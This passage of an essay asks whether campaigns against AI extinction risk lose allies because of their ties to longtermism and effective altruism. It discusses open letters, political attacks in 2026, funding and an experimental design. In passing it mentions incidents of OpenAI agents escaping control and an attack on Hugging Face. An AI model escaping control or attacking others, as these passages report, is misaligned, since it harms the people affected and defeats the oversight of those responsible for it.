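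The extinction statement was a single sentence, so people could sign it without agreeing on why extinction would be bad. Goudarzi (2023) lists Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the signers, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed. Richards and colleagues responded in a Noema essay, partly by comparing the appeal to future generations with Pascal's wager, although the statement made no such appeal. This suggests that some readers took the statement to be making a longtermist argument. But Richards and colleagues also thought a rogue AI was extremely unlikely to cause extinction, and that was enough for them to reject the statement's priorities.

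The Future of Life Institute also organised the superintelligence statement. Its signers wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. They included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. The Center for AI Safety called the signers a bipartisan coalition. Such a wide range of support suggests that the institute's reputation for longtermism did not drive away most potential supporters. However, many of the signers had probably never heard of longtermism, whereas AI ethics researchers had. The association may therefore have driven away a small group of experts without much effect on the general public.

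Employees of the leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. They feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress would then become too fast for humans to control. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reports one count in which the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their careers or never seen the letter.

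Mowshowitz approves of the letter's vagueness about existential threats because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares thought the letter understated the danger, and objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because AI also has the potential to wipe us out. The letter left out both extinction and future generations, so the number of signatures doesn't show whether leaving out future generations attracted signers.

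Support for slowing down has also grown because AI has changed. Many technology leaders opposed the pause proposed in 2023, but in September 2026 Altman and Hassabis supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Amodei as explaining that the models of 2023 weren't powerful enough to act coherently in the world or to carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He doesn't cite a change of mind about future generations in this explanation.

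### Political attacks in 2026

After Amodei's essay, members of the Trump administration began to attack effective altruism by name. Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Emil Michael, an under secretary there, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that organisations linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In November, AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported that a White House memo had accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families".

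These attacks mostly name the wider movement, effective altruism. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine helped to inspire that movement, thinks longtermism helped provoke them. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he says the administration was reacting to the part of the movement that works on catastrophic risks, some of whose members argue that losing all future generations would far outweigh any short-term concern. But Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the administration had more immediate reasons, fearing that it would lose ground to China and hurt a stock market that depended on AI companies. Trump called the idea of AI taking over "a hoax", and someone who believes that is unlikely to support AI safety, whatever it is called.

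Campaigns could still lose allies if the attacks influence other people. Forlini reports fears that the attacks would break up an emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules. The effective altruism movement is an easy target for a Republican administration, because 70% of its members lean left and some have argued for open borders. If conservatives stay away for those reasons, the campaigns are losing allies because of their connection with effective altruism, not with longtermism in particular.

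The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* shows how such an attack works. It traces the two non-profits that helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier*, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, to effective altruist donors and institutions. Some of the links are substantial, such as grants from the movement's funders. Others are weak, such as a Guidelight leader's account on an effective altruist forum. The article also describes the letter as a call to slow AI down, although the signers asked only for the means to do so. Its complaint is about who made the recommendations, since it concedes that they "could very well serve to mitigate existential risk".

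Some writers on the left attacked effective altruism in the same weeks. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, Futrelle (2026) considers the movement's other excesses far worse than its warnings about AI. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth.

So far the attacks don't seem to have reduced concern about AI. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reports that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the administration's campaign began. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. However, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance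 to them. Jacob Coxon's resignation and the news about OpenAI's escaped agents increased concern over the same period, so it is impossible to tell from the polls whether concern would have grown faster without the attacks.

In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes a coalition that came to include Bernie Sanders and much of the left, putting Sanders on the same side as the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson and the podcaster Joe Rogan. Sun says that people on the left had long distrusted AI safety researchers because they saw them as part of the same "Silicon Valley tribe" as the companies. She thinks the attack on Hugging Face changed people's minds because it had really happened, whereas campaigners had talked about extinction for years with less effect. Her account supports the view that campaigns once lost allies because of their associations, but she describes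 an association with the technology industry rather than with longtermism.

Sun also mentions a simpler reason the coalition took so long to form, which is that many of the more technocratic people in AI safety weren't sure they wanted to work with Sanders or Carlson, or to build a mass movement at all. So campaigns may have missed some allies because they didn't look for them.

### Other explanations for the splits

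Many people stay away from campaigns against extinction from AI because they don't believe in the danger. Bristow and colleagues compare stereotypes of the AI ethics and alignment camps, and suggest that a root difference is how likely each thinks it is that AI will escape control. The alignment camp expects that developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while the ethics camp considers this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. The psychologist Steven Pinker is also sceptical, arguing that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep increasing until it becomes superintelligence. Alexander replies, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will at some point exceed people. Their disagreement doesn't depend on how much anyone cares about future generations.

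Competition for money and attention also causes conflict, and a researcher who loses a grant has reason to resent the decision whatever the winner believes about the far future. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a country that ignores its aviation engineers and pays recent graduates and eccentric bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and attack people with drones. Bristow and colleagues report that AI ethics researchers feel they have lost funding, talent and political influence to work on existential risk, though people on the other side dispute this.

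Bristow and colleagues also describe how some people in AI safety have treated AI ethics researchers, for example by dismissing their concerns as "pet issues". Some of those researchers had suffered professionally for raising these concerns. According to Computing, Google fired Gebru for drawing attention to the risks of language models. It would be understandable if she didn't want to join forces with people who said those risks were minor.

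People on the left and right also distrust the companies. Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead" and slow down if they thought their models were dangerous, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He suspected that they feared lawsuits over cyberattacks and wanted regulations to protect them from competitors. Many critics of the pause letter likewise thought some of its signers had caused the problems they were warning about. A warning from an AI executive would arouse this suspicion even if the executive cared only about people now alive.

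People who agree that AI is dangerous may want different policies. Torres wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, most of the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted to keep the option of slowing down, and Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their coauthors on "Stochastic Parrots" wanted transparency and accountability. Each could refuse to sign the others' letters because of these policy differences, even if they all agreed about longtermism.

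These explanations aren't entirely separate from longtermism. The DAIR reply argues that longtermism leads people to ignore present harms, so its objection to longtermism is partly an objection to where the attention goes. Removing the label might soften these critics' opposition a little. But they would still disagree about what AI can do and which laws to pass, and these disagreements seem to me to explain most of their refusal.

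### Money, staff and honesty about motives

Campaigns could also lose allies by distancing themselves from longtermists, who supplied much of the early money and many of the staff. According to Scribner, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a reported $30 million in 2017, and groups linked to the movement have paid for safety research for years. The Stanford Review reports that METR and Redwood Research, which independently investigated the attack on Hugging Face, both have founders from the movement. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP that effective altruists' interest in AI put him off at first. He now believes that nobody would take the issue very seriously without them.

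Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and the title of a recent update on its AI programme refers to "navigating transformative AI", not to the long term. This doesn't show that it has abandoned longtermism. It doesn't even show that it changed its name to avoid the label, since "Open Philanthropy" didn't refer to longtermism either. The new name hasn't protected it from critics, as The Stanford Review still traces grants to it. Similarly, AFP reports that Amodei now distances himself from effective altruism, but the administration's supporters still link his warnings to it.

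Concealing a longtermist motive could harm a campaign more than having one. A reader who learns from a hostile article that the organisers share funders and friends may wonder what else they have left out. In the 2022 discussion, MacAskill was nervous about any plan that didn't promote what its supporters fundamentally believed, and another participant thought the most honest approach was to be open about both the philosophy and the forecast. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP he saw the scrutiny as an opportunity to open up, because people were now curious about the movement.

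Campaigners can be open without beginning every warning with longtermism. Someone who fears for both living people and future generations can honestly give a senator the first reason and mention the second if asked. Denying the second reason, or secretly relying on it when choosing policies, would be deceptive. For example, a campaigner who supports a fifty-year halt mainly for the sake of future generations shouldn't tell voters that the halt is clearly in their own interest.

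### Proposals for joint work

Bristow and colleagues warn that dividing people into two camps worsens conflict and leaves fewer people whom both sides trust. They point out that both camps blame competitive pressure and weak accountability for AI's harms, doubt that companies take responsibility seriously, and support many of the same policies. The Future of Life Institute argued similarly in 2023, describing present and future harms as "not mutually exclusive" and citing its support for the EU's AI Act.

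Disclosure laws are an obvious place to start. The DAIR reply called for companies to document their training data and model architectures. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wants companies to be more transparent about how they train their most advanced models, use them internally and guard against their risks. One law could require all of this. AI ethics researchers could use the information to look for discrimination, and safety researchers to look for signs that a company was losing control of its models.

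Both groups could also support making companies pay for the damage their systems cause. The DAIR reply called for builders to be accountable for their products' outputs, and even Sacks cites product liability as a reason for companies to be careful. But liability is more useful against present harms, because nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. People who fear extinction would still need rules that apply before a company launches a dangerous system.

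Some joint work has already begun. In March 2026, Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. The coalition that Sun describes also brought together people angry about data centres and people afraid of losing control of AI. Members of such a coalition will probably find it easier to agree that companies are reckless than to agree on what to do about it. They are likely to keep disagreeing about the open release of AI models.

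To address Greenwood's complaint, campaigns could also give more of their money and leading positions to experienced safety engineers from fields such as aviation. They could do this without settling any philosophical dispute, and it might reassure people who distrust the current movement's background more than its conclusions.

### Evidence that would show an effect

An experiment could test whether the longtermist label drives people away. Researchers would first ask participants whether they accept longtermism and how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction. Weeks later, they would send all the participants the same invitation to join a real campaign for a particular AI law. A randomly chosen half would also read a truthful note that some of the campaign's funders are longtermists. If the label drives people away, the note should reduce sign-ups among people who reject longtermism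 but take the danger seriously. It should have little effect on people who think the danger is imaginary, since few of them would have joined anyway.

Such an experiment could use about 900 people in each group who reject longtermism but still worry about AI, though researchers would have to invite many more to find them. If 20% of these people would join without the note, groups of that size would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%. Researchers should also count any longtermists who join because of the note, to find out whether the campaign loses supporters overall.

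AI ethics researchers would be harder to study this way, because there are too few of them and most already know who funds whom. Organisers of open letters could record whom they invited, who refused and why, preferably before the argument became public. Researchers could also compare how often people accepted grants or invitations from Open Philanthropy before and after it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, using a funder that kept its name as a control. But so many people already know the two are the same organisation that this comparison might miss a real effect.
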